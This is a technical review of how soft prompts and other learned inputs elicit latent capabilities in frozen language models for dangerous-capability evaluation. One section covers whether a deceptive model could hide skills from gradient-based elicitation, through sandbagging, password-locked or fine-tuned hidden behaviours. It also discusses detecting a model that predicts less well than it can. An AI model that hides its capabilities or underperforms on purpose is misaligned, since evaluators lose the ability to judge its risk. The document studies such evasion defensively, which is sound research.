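At the other extreme, a text prompt that is far longer than the question and answer can make the model give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. The theorem does not specify how long the prompt would have to be for this to happen in a real model. It is probably not a problem at ordinary lengths, since models often give different answers to different questions about the same long document.

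### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues explain prompting in terms of probability. A model trained on many tasks learns to infer from the text so far which task it is probably doing, and an ideal model would predict

Pr(next token | text) = Σ Pr(next token | task, text) × Pr(task | text),

where the sum covers all the tasks in its training. A prompt is extra evidence that changes the probabilities of the tasks. For example, the question "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" makes sentiment classification more likely than translation. If a task had zero probability in training, no text prompt can raise it.

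They tested this with coin flips. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with a different, randomly chosen probability of heads. After *n* flips with *h* heads, the best possible prediction for the next flip is

Pr(heads) = (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The new task was to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. An ideal prompt would make the model predict a 0.2 probability of heads, whatever flips came next. A text prompt for this model is a list of made-up flips. With one head in six flips, the prediction is 2/8 = 0.25, and if the next real flip is heads, it rises to 3/9 ≈ 0.33. With 20 heads in 100 flips, the prediction starts at 0.206, and one more head raises it only to 0.214. So a text prompt can work well for this task, but it has to be long.

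A soft prompt of six vectors made the transformer's predictions optimal. It outperformed every text prompt of the same length, but there are only 2⁶ = 64 of those. The training distribution covered this coin, so in theory a long enough text prompt would also have worked. The soft prompt did better because it could convey much more evidence in six positions.

The researchers then tried sequences that each came from one of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. The best predictor starts at 50% and moves close to 20% or 80% once the first few flips show which coin it is. No text prompt can make an ideal version of the coin-trained model do this. A prompt with 50 heads and 50 tails gives the right starting prediction, but it also makes the model almost certain that the coin is fair, so the model would hardly respond to later flips. Training included every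 probability of heads equally, so more evidence always concentrates the model's belief around a single value, never two.

This proof does not cover soft prompts, because their vectors are unlike any input from training. In the experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions for the mixture but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors, while full fine-tuning and LoRA both succeeded.

The model needed little extra to predict the mixture of two coins. With one soft prompt for each coin, ordinary software could run the model twice, once with each prompt, and give more weight to the predictions that had fitted the flips better so far. If both prompts were optimal for their own coins, the combined prediction would be optimal for the mixture. An evaluator who tried only a single prefix would miss that the model could be used this way.

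This account is harder to apply to large language models because nobody knows exactly which tasks their training covered. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for such a model. They also found that soft prompts could make an untrained transformer predict coin flips fairly well, which the account does not explain.

### What success and failure tell an evaluator

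The second premise is well supported when a soft prompt and a text prompt have the same length. When the text can be longer, the evidence mainly shows that training can find a compact input that works where the equivalent text might be very long and hard to find, which would still be useful to an evaluator. But none of these studies compared soft prompts with a thorough search for text prompts on a large model and a difficult task, so they do not show how often soft prompts would reveal a capability that text prompts had missed.

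Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes to learn which skills a model has, because if a prefix fails, the model probably lacks a skill that the task needs. But one of their own experiments, though only a single run, shows that training a prefix can fail even when the model has the skills. They trained prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors for a 32-layer model that had already learned the four list tasks. The prefixes with 10 and 100 vectors worked on all four tasks, but the 50-vector prefix failed on three of them.

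Prefixes also sometimes did better than expected from the theory. In one task, the model had to keep only the numbers that occur at least a set number of times in a list. This task involves counting, like the double histogram, and is not a combination of the four tasks the models had learned. Yet 100-vector prefixes reached about 50% accuracy in the 16-layer and 32-layer models. Petrov and colleagues concluded that combining known skills may not fully explain when prefixes work.

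A failed prefix is therefore weak evidence that a skill is absent. The evidence is stronger if the evaluator has tried several lengths and starting points, and if the same procedure has brought out skills of similar difficulty that the model is known to have. Even then, someone with access to the weights may be able to add the missing skill with little effort, as LoRA did for the double histogram.

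## What a successful learned input proves

A successful learned input proves that the frozen model and the input can do the task together. The third premise in the argument for learned inputs is the stronger claim that the model already had the ability. To test that claim, an evaluator has to find out whether the ability came from the trained weights. If the model will only be available through a text service, the evaluator also has to find out whether ordinary text could have brought out the ability.

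### Repeating the experiment on an untrained network

To find out what the weights contributed, researchers can train the same kind of input for a network with the same structure but random weights. This untrained-network control shows how much the input, the output mapping and the network's general structure can achieve without any earlier training.

Elsayed and colleagues used learned inputs to try to make image classifiers with random weights read handwritten digits. Five of the six networks scored between 10% and 45%, where guessing scores 10%. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, scored 93.3%, less than two points below the 95.0% it reached after training on photographs. The researchers concluded that the original training matters, but were surprised that the other five did so badly, because random networks have a rich structure that an input might exploit. They suggested that the random weights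 might be badly scaled.

*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) followed up this suggestion. Image classifiers like these contain batch normalisation layers, which keep signals in a standard range by subtracting a recorded average and correcting for a recorded spread. In a new network, the software sets the average to zero and the spread to one, so the layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network to record the average and spread of the signals reaching each of these layers. They then froze the network, including its random weights, and trained an input for the digits.

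| Network | Trained on photographs (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random weights (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random weights, layers adjusted (Englert and Lazić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

Two other random networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, scored 91.8% and 91.1%. The adjustment may not explain the whole improvement, because Englert and Lazić also stretched each digit over the full picture and blended it in faintly, which worked better than putting it inside a frame. Still, the choice of control makes a big difference, since training on photographs appears to add 79 points for ResNet V2 101 when the first random network is the control and about six when the second is.

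### Why random weights can be enough

Englert and Lazić also proved that reprogramming works for a simple kind of random network. Its output is

*N*(*x*) = Σⱼ *aⱼ* max(0, *wⱼ*·*x*),

where each neuron *j* has random weights *wⱼ* and a random sign and fixed size for *aⱼ*. The new task has two classes, which are noisy copies of a pattern and of its exact opposite. The sign of the output gives the answer.

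By chance, about half the neurons push the output in the right direction for the class that activates them, and the rest push it in the wrong direction. The trained program is a fixed set of numbers added to every input, chosen to give the neurons that push in the wrong direction a negative shift and the others no shift.

For example, suppose one class consists of the input (1, 1) and the other of (−1, −1). A network adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, *x₁*) and max(0, −*x₂*), so it gives 1 for both classes. Adding the program (0, 1) to every input doesn't change the first neuron's output, but the second's becomes max(0, −*x₂* − 1), which is zero for both classes. The network then gives 1 for the first class and 0 for the second.

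To shift every neuron separately, the program must satisfy one equation per neuron, using one adjustable number per input dimension. It can do this if the network has no more neurons than input dimensions, which is the main condition of the proof. With a large enough input and some limits on the noise, the expected accuracy can be as close to 100% as desired. The program's design depends on the pattern that defines the classes, so all the knowledge of the task comes from the program.

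Training can destroy the variety that makes this possible. Englert and Lazić show that very long training on certain simple datasets leaves every neuron either inactive or pointing in one of two directions. No program can then do much better than guessing for about half of all possible patterns, so a trained network can score lower than a random one.

### What random transformers can do

Untrained transformers are also easy to reprogram. Genewein and colleagues trained six soft-prompt vectors for a one-layer transformer with random weights and made it a near-optimal predictor of coin flips, both for coins with any probability of heads and for the mixture of two coins described earlier. One likely reason is that a random attention head gives all positions roughly equal weight, so its output is close to an average of the flips so far. That average reflects the share of heads, which is most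 of what a predictor needs. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and has no attention.

The researchers trained the vectors on sequences of 50 flips, and the predictions quickly got worse beyond that length. When they gave a soft prompt to a transformer already trained on coin flips, its predictions for a single coin stayed good up to 200 flips. The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that testing on longer or otherwise different inputs can help distinguish a trained skill from a lucky use of random structure.

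Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested harder tasks in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They froze the middle of a two-layer random transformer and trained its output layer and its embeddings, which represent each token and position. The transformer reached 100% accuracy on all four tasks: adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, finding the value that followed a marker earlier in a list, and adding numbers modulo 199, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock.

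This method trains the output layer as well as the input embeddings. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings, the transformer still scored 100% on three tasks but only 1.2% on new modular sums. Training only the output layer did not produce near-perfect accuracy on any task. Accuracy also depended heavily on size. When they trained both parts but used embeddings of 16 numbers instead of 1,024, the transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition and 26.6% on ordinary addition.

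Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before any training. This may help explain why transformers learn arithmetic so readily, but it means that calling an ability "latent" is almost useless for judging a particular model. If nearly any wide transformer can add ten-digit numbers given suitable embeddings, then a model's success at addition is little evidence of what it learned in training.

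Random transformers are much worse at storing facts. In another experiment, transformers had to memorise 262,144 arbitrary answers, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. A fully trained transformer got 80.5% right, while a random one with only its embeddings and output layer trained got 4.5%. The random one also stored less per trained parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. The untrained-network control is therefore harder to pass for tasks that follow a short rule than for tasks that need many facts.

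A random-network control can be far too easy to pass on language tasks. A random network would almost certainly have failed with Eyuboglu and colleagues' Kalamang prefix, even though the prefix supplied most of the knowledge of the language. That failure would have shown only that the task needs a model that can already read and write English.

A better control would be a model with similar general training that never had a chance to learn the skill. A developer that filters hazardous biology out of its training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, could train the same soft prompt for a filtered and an unfiltered version of the model. If both versions did equally well, the prompt probably supplied what the filter had removed, or the skill did not depend on that material. Few outside evaluators will have access to both versions.

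### Taking the language model out

Another test is to remove the frozen model and see whether the trained parts around it can do the task alone. Researchers have done this with forecasting systems such as Time-LLM, which feeds converted time series through a frozen Llama model.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) retrained Time-LLM and two similar systems, CALF and OneFitsAll, in three reduced versions. One version had no language model, and the other two replaced it with a single attention layer or one small transformer block. On 13 datasets with two measures of error each, the best of the reduced versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

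These counts exaggerate the case against language models because three reduced versions compete with one full version. If all four were equally good, a reduced version would come first in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons by chance. The result for Time-LLM is much stronger, because the small transformer block alone had a lower average error than Time-LLM on 10 of the 13 datasets. But Tan and colleagues could not fully reproduce Time-LLM's published accuracy. Against the published figures, which cover eight datasets, the block wins on only two, though it loses by less than 5% on the others. The language model added at most a little accuracy and made training far slower. On a weather dataset, the full system took 50 hours to train and the version with the block took just over two minutes.

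They also gave CALF's language model random weights. When both versions were frozen, the pretrained one had a lower average error than the random one on seven of eight datasets, but by about 2% or less.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that such tests were too small and too similar to the training data. They trained a system on 55 datasets and tested it on ten of them and on seven it had never seen. A version that fed the converted data into a frozen GPT-2 had a lower average error than the version with no language model on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. On new stock-market data, its error was 31% lower. The language model also received a written description of each dataset, so some of the advantage may come from its ability to use that text.

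Their results also show why an evaluator needs more than one control. A frozen GPT-2 with random weights gave worse results than no language model on all 17 datasets, probably because it scrambled information that the trained parts then had to recover. On road-traffic data, the error was 0.285 with random weights, 0.278 with pretrained weights and 0.263 with no language model. An evaluator who compared the pretrained model only with the random one could conclude that it helped, even though the error was lower with no language model.

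The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models' contribution mixed. It warns that if someone removes the model and also changes the data preparation or the amount of tuning, they are testing a different system.

Other studies support the view that language training helps with forecasting. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports that when models are trained on time series, those that start with random weights stop improving while those that start with language-trained weights continue to improve. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) argues that language training gives a model an internal representation of sequences that it can reuse for forecasting. If so, forecasting systems do draw on something latent in the model. But Time-LLM's good forecasts alone were not evidence of this, since a tiny network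 could forecast almost as well.

### A checklist of controls

An evaluator who has trained a successful input can test the main alternative explanations with five controls.

1. **Random weights.** Train the same input for several random networks of the same structure, and first check that their internal signals are well scaled. If they do as well as the real model, its training contributed nothing.
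2. **The mapping without the model.** Remove the frozen model and retrain whatever is left. A soft prompt does nothing by itself, so the equivalent is a small separate network trained on the same examples. If it does as well, the task was easy enough to learn from the examples.
3. **Scrambled labels.** Train again after assigning the answers to the examples at random. Accuracy on those examples then shows how many answers the input can memorise. If accuracy on new examples improves too, the model probably had some of the skill already or the test has a fault.
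4. **Held-out task types.** Train on some kinds of problem and test on a kind that needs the same skill but different facts. With Kalamang, the test could use words missing from the textbook.
5. **Equal budgets.** Give each version the same number of trained parameters, the same examples and the same effort in choosing settings. Otherwise the winner may just have had more room or more tuning.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a frozen model can find security flaws. Each question shows four pieces of code, one of which has a flaw, so guessing scores 25%. The evaluator trains a 16-token soft prompt on three kinds of flaw. The small network in the comparison has as many trained parameters as the soft prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

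| Version | New questions on the same kinds of flaw | Questions on a fourth kind |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with an ordinary prompt | 31% | 30% |
| Frozen model with the soft prompt | 74% | 61% |
| Random weights with a soft prompt | 27% | 25% |
| Small separate network | 46% | 28% |
| Frozen model, soft prompt trained on scrambled labels | 33% | 32% |

The random network's failure is unsurprising because it cannot read code. The small network scores 46%, which means the examples contain clues that take little understanding to use, such as flawed code tending to be longer. Those clues barely help with the fourth kind of flaw, where the small network scores 28% and the frozen model still scores 61%.

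This 33-point difference is the best evidence that the model already had much of the skill, because the training examples contained no facts about the fourth kind. The examples could still have taught a general rule, such as checking whether a program validates its input. The evaluator could investigate this by using excess description length to measure how much information the training supplied.

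The drop from 74% to 61% suggests that the prompt also contained some information about the three kinds it was trained on. The fourth kind doesn't seem to be much harder, since the ordinary prompt does about equally well on both sets. If the soft prompt had scored only 32% on the fourth kind, we would probably conclude that it had supplied most of the improvement, even though the random network would have failed just as badly.

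### Inputs that no text produces

Passing all these controls would not show that an ordinary user could bring out the skill. *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz et al., 2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. It argues that comparing soft prompts with text can therefore be misleading, and that unreadable prompts could be used to manipulate a model.

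*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that a transformer sees only the embeddings of real tokens during training, so it never learns how to treat the space between those embeddings. Replacing each vector in a soft prompt with the nearest real token produces gibberish that loses all of the performance improvement. The paper therefore describes soft prompts as closer to a restricted form of fine-tuning than to clever prompting.

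*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025), which proposes testing models with soft prompts, acknowledges that they exploit a model in this way and argues that this is their purpose. The argument is convincing for a model with public weights, but less so for a text-only service.

Even a soft prompt very close to a real word may have nothing to do with that word's meaning. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained 4,800 embeddings that made frozen models generate, detect or classify 40 kinds of object. They found that they could do this with a tiny change to the embedding of almost any word. In one case, the model drew a vase from an embedding whose nearest word was "cat". The changes worked mainly by affecting the last layers of the part of the model that processes text, much like an adversarial attack, and were specific to the model and the starting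 word. These were image models, so large language models may behave differently.

### Describing soft prompts in words

Researchers have had more success when they use the model itself to interpret a soft prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) run the soft prompt through the model and copy the resulting internal values into blank positions at the end of a second text, which lists descriptions of several other tasks. The model then continues the list. For a prompt trained to classify film reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

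Ramati and colleagues tested this on five simple classification tasks but reported results for only four, because the soft prompts for the fifth were inaccurate and hard to interpret. The descriptions tended to be more accurate when the soft prompt was longer or worked better. They also exposed shortcuts. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the descriptions often mentioned words that happen to go with a particular answer in that dataset, and the models then tended to favour that answer. An evaluator could use the descriptions to check whether a soft prompt succeeded by exploiting such clues. However, the researchers warn that the descriptions can't replace the soft prompts and may not make a model answer in the required form.

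Trainers can also make soft prompts easier to describe. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trains four vectors to make a small Gemma model behave as if it had been told "Be concise." When the vectors came before the user's message, as is usual, they closed 97% of the gap in behaviour, but the model described them poorly, in one case as just "Rewrite." When they filled the blank in phrases such as "Be ___", they closed 99% of the gap and the model described them as "Be concise."

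That instruction had a text version from the start, so the result doesn't show that every soft prompt has one. The researchers also used soft prompts to copy a literary style that they had produced by changing the model's internal values directly. The usual soft prompt closed 76% of the gap, and the one in a phrase closed 66%. The model's descriptions of the one in a phrase included a real author, J.G. Ballard, and characters that do not seem to exist. Making a soft prompt readable may therefore reduce its performance when the behaviour is hard to express in words, though this was one test on one model.

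The most direct evidence on converting soft prompts to text comes from *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026). They trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into fluent descriptions. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. This is better than the gibberish produced by converting soft prompts to their nearest tokens.

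### What text-only users could reach

It might be impossible to recover the lost 68% with text, or the translator might have chosen poor wording. Kongsomjit and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept, so a better translator or a direct search for prompts might recover more. Text can also be much longer than a short description, and the coin-flip experiments suggest that extra length can help.

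An evaluator can start by putting the soft prompt's training examples into the context as ordinary text, as many as will fit. Any user with similar examples could do the same. The evaluator can then try descriptions of the soft prompt and start an automated search from those that work best. If some text brings out the ability, users can reach it through a text-only service, and people can read the text to check whether it gives away the answers.

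If every text prompt the evaluator tries fails, the ability may be harder for ordinary users to reach, but a determined group could still find one that works. Evaluators should therefore report two scores, one for the best text prompt and one for the soft prompt. The text score is the better estimate of what users of a hosted service can do now. The soft-prompt score applies to anyone who has the weights, including someone who steals them.

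## Prompt length as a measure of how accessible a capability is

An evaluator can also check how long a soft prompt must be to bring out an ability. An ability that needs one trained vector seems easier to reach than one that needs 500. Ross Nordby, an independent researcher, turned this idea into a measurement in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, which he posted online in February 2024 and released as a preprint in May 2025. The paper is the most direct proposal for using learned inputs to look for dangerous capabilities.

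### Conditional distance and saturation

Nordby trains soft prompts of several lengths for the same task and records the loss that the frozen model reaches with each. The conditional distance from a model *M* to a task is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold *T*:

C(*M*, *D*, *T*) = min { *n* : L(*M*, *D*, *n*) ≤ *T* }.

*D* is the set of examples for the task, and L(*M*, *D*, *n*) is the loss with a trained prompt of *n* tokens. Suppose the loss is 3.0 without a prompt, 1.2 with one token, 0.6 with two and 0.5 with three. If *T* is 0.7, the conditional distance is two.

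Many tasks have no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly looks for saturation, the point where more tokens stop helping. The paper's formula for this has a mistake. It reads

S(*M*, *D*) = min { *n* : L(*M*, *D*, *n* + 1) − L(*M*, *D*, *n*) ≤ ε },

where ε is the smallest improvement that counts. When an extra token lowers the loss, the difference is negative, so it is below ε however large the improvement. In the example, the first token changes the loss by −1.8, and the formula would put saturation at zero tokens. Nordby evidently meant to subtract the other way round:

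S(*M*, *D*) = min { *n* : L(*M*, *D*, *n*) − L(*M*, *D*, *n* + 1) ≤ ε }.

Even this version can stop too early, because a single unhelpful token satisfies it. In one of Nordby's experiments, one token raised the loss slightly, but four tokens lowered it. It would be safer to choose the shortest prompt whose loss is within ε of the best loss at any length.

Saturation also doesn't measure how well the model does the task. A model that already does its best without a prompt saturates at zero tokens, and so does a model that no prompt can help.

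### Results on small models

Nordby ran most of the experiments on three open language models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The table shows the losses for the largest of the three. The loss is the average of −log Pr(correct token), so zero is perfect.

| Task | No prompt | 1 soft token | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
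| Repeat a five-token string | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Find a route across a board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Predict ordinary text from the training data | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

When the task was to repeat one token, a single soft token cut the loss from 19.8 to 0.158, raising the typical probability of the right token from about 2.5 in a billion to 85%. The behaviour is easy to bring out but very simple, since the model only has to output the same token at every position.

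The results for longer strings are less orderly. With a threshold of 1, the nine-token string needs 16 soft tokens and the five-token string needs 64, so the shorter string counts as less accessible by this measure. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and thinks that better settings and more computing power would very likely have fixed it.

In the route-finding task, the model sees an eight-by-eight board with some squares blocked and writes the moves from A to B as compass directions. Some training routes contain wasted or invalid moves, so Nordby gives the soft prompt two extra numbers, the counts of each. A small trained network converts these numbers into the prompt's vectors. After training, an evaluator can ask for a route with no wasted or invalid moves.

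The loss was close to its lowest at about 16 tokens and slightly higher at 64. A longer prompt should be able to do at least as well as a shorter one, but most of the larger models' losses were still falling when Nordby stopped training. Much of the improvement from the first token probably came from learning the format, since guessing evenly among four directions gives a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, not far above the 1.08 reached with one token. With one soft token, the 70M model produced well-formatted lists of moves that had little to do with the board. The 410M model solved one sample board perfectly and wrongly labeled another unsolvable.

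Early saturation can make a skill look more accessible than it is. When predicting the token eight places ahead, the 410M model gained little after the first soft token, but its loss of 7.10 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.08%. Nordby suspects that the prompt was just pushing the model towards common tokens.

Ordinary text prediction on the models' training data did not improve. Nordby expected this, because training had already optimised the models for that task. A clear improvement would have been a warning sign, since it could have meant that a model had been predicting less well than it was able to.

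Nordby also compared the base version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, with a version fine-tuned for chat. The chat version was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but giving both versions 64-token soft prompts narrowed the gap in loss from 0.0245 to 0.0087.

### Lower loss without better chess

Chess needed by far the longest prompts. Nordby trained these prompts on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves such as "e2e4 e7e5", and gave the prompt both players' ratings. The 70M model's loss fell from 2.99 without a prompt to 0.994 with 512 soft tokens, and did not improve with 1,024. The 160M model's loss fell from 2.40 to 0.910 with 1,024 tokens.

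These look like large improvements, but the models still struggled to produce legal moves. In one sample, the best model continued a game in almost the right format but with illegal moves. Other samples turned into unrelated characters. Nordby concludes that the models may have no significant chess ability, only components that a long prompt can reuse to get surface features right. Another possibility is that the models have a chess skill that depends on a different notation.

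By a rough calculation, someone who knew only the rules of chess and picked legal moves at random would have a slightly lower loss than the best soft prompt's 0.910. Chess positions have about 32 legal moves on average, so picking at random gives a loss of ln 32 ≈ 3.5 per move. Pythia's tokenizer splits a move such as "e2e4" into four tokens, which makes the loss about 0.87 per token.

The same problem appears in larger models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on as few as 29 worked solutions from a stronger model recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion weights. In versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, the loss on held-out solutions improved, but reasoning improved only slightly or got worse. An evaluator should therefore base the threshold on task success, such as the share of moves that are legal or the share of security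 flaws found, and use the loss only for training.

The chess results also show how much the saturation point depends on ε. For the 70M model, each extra token lowered the loss by an average of 0.02 between 4 and 16 tokens, 0.004 between 16 and 64, 0.0005 between 64 and 256, and 0.00006 between 256 and 512. Saturation therefore comes at around 16 tokens if ε is 0.01 and at around 256 if ε is 0.0001. Nordby places it at around 512.

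Long prompts also have more room to supply a skill. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector gave Pythia-160M about 396 bits of information about a text, and that capacity grew almost linearly up to 32 vectors. If that continued, 1,024 vectors would hold about 51 kilobytes, enough for a large collection of common openings. The small networks that produced Nordby's vectors had about 102 million trained parameters, although they output only 786,432 numbers for any given pair of ratings. So if the models had started to play well, it would have been hard to tell whether they already had the ability or the prompts had supplied it. Nordby did not train prompts for random networks or use the other controls that could help distinguish these explanations.

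### Whether a model can hide from gradients

Nordby makes the strong claim that a differentiable model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts", even if it might conceal them from a person reading its answers. The gradients used to train the model can also trace the effect of each number in a soft prompt. Nordby therefore sees soft prompts as a defence against deceptive models.

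Gradients can be calculated, but they may not lead to the hidden skill. Suppose a skill switches on with strength max(0, *s* − 0.9), where *s* measures how closely the prompt matches a secret pattern, from 0 to 1. At *s* = 0.95 the strength is 0.05, and the gradient points towards a better match. At *s* = 0.3 the strength is zero and small changes to the prompt don't affect it, so the gradient is zero and doesn't reveal the skill. Training could still have built the skill, because its examples contained the pattern. Real models seldom have a switch this sharp, but a weak gradient can also send the search towards a worse solution.

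Nordby's experiments contain likely examples of such failures, including the five-token string and the 64-token route-finding prompt. The small rise in loss on ordinary text also suggests that training did not always find a harmless prompt, let alone the best one. Some abilities may also be impossible to elicit with any prefix, as Petrov and colleagues argued from their work on attention.

The paper lists limitations that qualify its claim. Training can be sensitive to its settings, and the best settings may change with the task and the prompt's length. Longer prompts can take longer to train, and they work only if the model can attend accurately to all their tokens. Differences between datasets can look like changes in ability. Nordby ran everything on a single consumer graphics card and had to stop training most of the prompts while they were still improving.

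All these problems make a capability look more distant than it is, so a safety test that relies on this measurement could understate the risk. If a 16-token prompt reaches the threshold, the conditional distance is at most 16. If it fails, the cause may be poor training, and a better-trained prompt of the same length might still succeed.

The training examples can also limit what a soft prompt finds. Redwood Research points out that a model might do better with strategies unlike a person's than by imitating human demonstrations. An evaluator may also be unable to collect enough demonstrations. And a model might pick up skills over a long task that short training examples would never exercise. In all these cases, the evaluator would miss the model's best performance even if the gradients worked perfectly.

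Nordby has proposed a contest to test the claim directly. One side fine-tunes a model to show some behaviour only for certain inputs, and tries to prevent soft prompts from bringing it out. The other side trains many large soft prompts to find that behaviour. Soft prompts are much less useful for dangerous-capability evaluations if the fine-tuning side can win, but evaluators can trust them more if it never does.

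One well-hidden behaviour would refute the claim, but repeated successes with soft prompts would support it only for the hiding methods that had been tried. Whoever fine-tunes the model to hide a behaviour should also be allowed to train it against soft prompts, since otherwise the test is too easy. Experiments with password-locked models are a limited version of this test.

### Comparing models of different widths

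Nordby wants a number that evaluators can track as models grow, and calls a behaviour "natural" to the model if it needs only one soft token. But a soft token is not a fixed unit. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B recite 792 tokens of random words. That behaviour is not natural to the model, even though the conditional distance to it is one.

A soft token has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, 1,024 in Pythia-410M and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a limit that shows why this matters. With *m* soft tokens of width *d*, a model can produce at most

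(1 + 2*r*/ε)^(*dm*)

different outputs. Here *r* is the size of the region that the embeddings occupy and ε is the smallest difference the model can detect. If *r* is 1 and ε is 0.5, the limit is 5^(*dm*). One token of width two then allows at most 25 outputs. Two tokens of width two allow 625, and so does one token of width four. In this formula, doubling the width has the same effect as doubling the length.

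An evaluator could therefore count trained numbers (*d* × *m*) instead of tokens, but this is only a partial correction. Kuratov and colleagues measured the information that one vector added about passages from books:

| Model | Numbers per vector | Information from one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 396 bits |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 431 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 2,120 bits |
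| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,866 bits |

Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing exact figures across models with different vocabularies, such as Pythia and Llama, but the differences are large. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same width, but each vector carries more than twice as much information in the Llama model. Four vectors in Llama-3.1-8B carry about as much as 49 in Pythia-160M. If a dangerous capability needed 49 soft tokens in an old model and four in a new one, it might be no more accessible in the new model.

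Wider tokens may partly explain why Nordby found that larger models often did better with the same number of tokens, and why Lester and colleagues had reported a similar result for T5. Token width probably matters little between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, whose vectors carry similar amounts of information, so comparisons between those two are more reliable.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a related measure that counts ordinary tokens. It calls a model *k*–ε controllable on a set of texts and target outputs if prompts of at most *k* tokens can produce all but a fraction ε of the targets. Prompts of up to ten tokens made the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage the model's top prediction at least 97% of the time. But the method searches for a new prompt for each passage and target, and such a prompt can force the answer, so the result shows how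 easy the model is to steer rather than what it can do.

Other measures don't count tokens. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts the trained parameters needed to reach a given share of the improvement from full fine-tuning, a threshold that means the same thing for every task. Nordby had no such threshold. But like tokens, trained parameters are not equal units.

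Excess description length comes closest to solving the problem, because it is measured in bits and requires no extra training runs. Donoway and colleagues also suggest dividing it by the number of trained parameters, which helps show whether there were too few parameters to store what the model could learn from the examples. The result depends on the training method and the order of the examples, so evaluators should keep the method fixed and average over several orders.

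### Soft prompts on larger models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Nordby's experiments or measured conditional distance in a larger model. Researchers have used soft prompts on much larger models for other purposes. For example, in an article on the AI company Aleph Alpha's website, Erkan recommends training a short soft prompt before running a benchmark so that models do not lose marks for format.

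The largest such study is by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They started with pairs of models that had 7 to 35 billion weights. In each pair, one model was an expert that its developers had made from the other through reinforcement learning. The researchers collected the expert's answers, generally kept only the correct ones, and trained a prompt of 256 vectors to make the frozen original reproduce them. They measured

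recovery = (score with the prompt − original score) / (expert's score − original score).

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of 23 comparisons, which covered mathematics, programming and multi-step agent tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a soft prompt raised one model's score from 24.90% to 45.65%, while the expert scored 44.05%. These tasks are much closer to dangerous ones than Nordby's were, and the results show that a fixed input can improve a long series of actions.

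Some of the recovery figures are less impressive than they look. The highest, 200%, comes from a test of 89 tasks on which the expert had gained only 2.6 percentage points. The researchers also reported the best score among the prompts they evaluated, which slightly inflates the prompts' results. In one bug-fixing comparison, the prompted model received the expert's predictions of where the bugs were.

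Zhang and colleagues varied the prompt's length for one expert in mathematics. Recovery was 90.0% with 32 vectors and 93.1% with 256. On Nordby's measure, the conditional distance would have been at most 32 with a threshold of 90% and at most 256 with a threshold of 93%. A single distance can hide how little the score changes with length, so it is better to report the score at every length.

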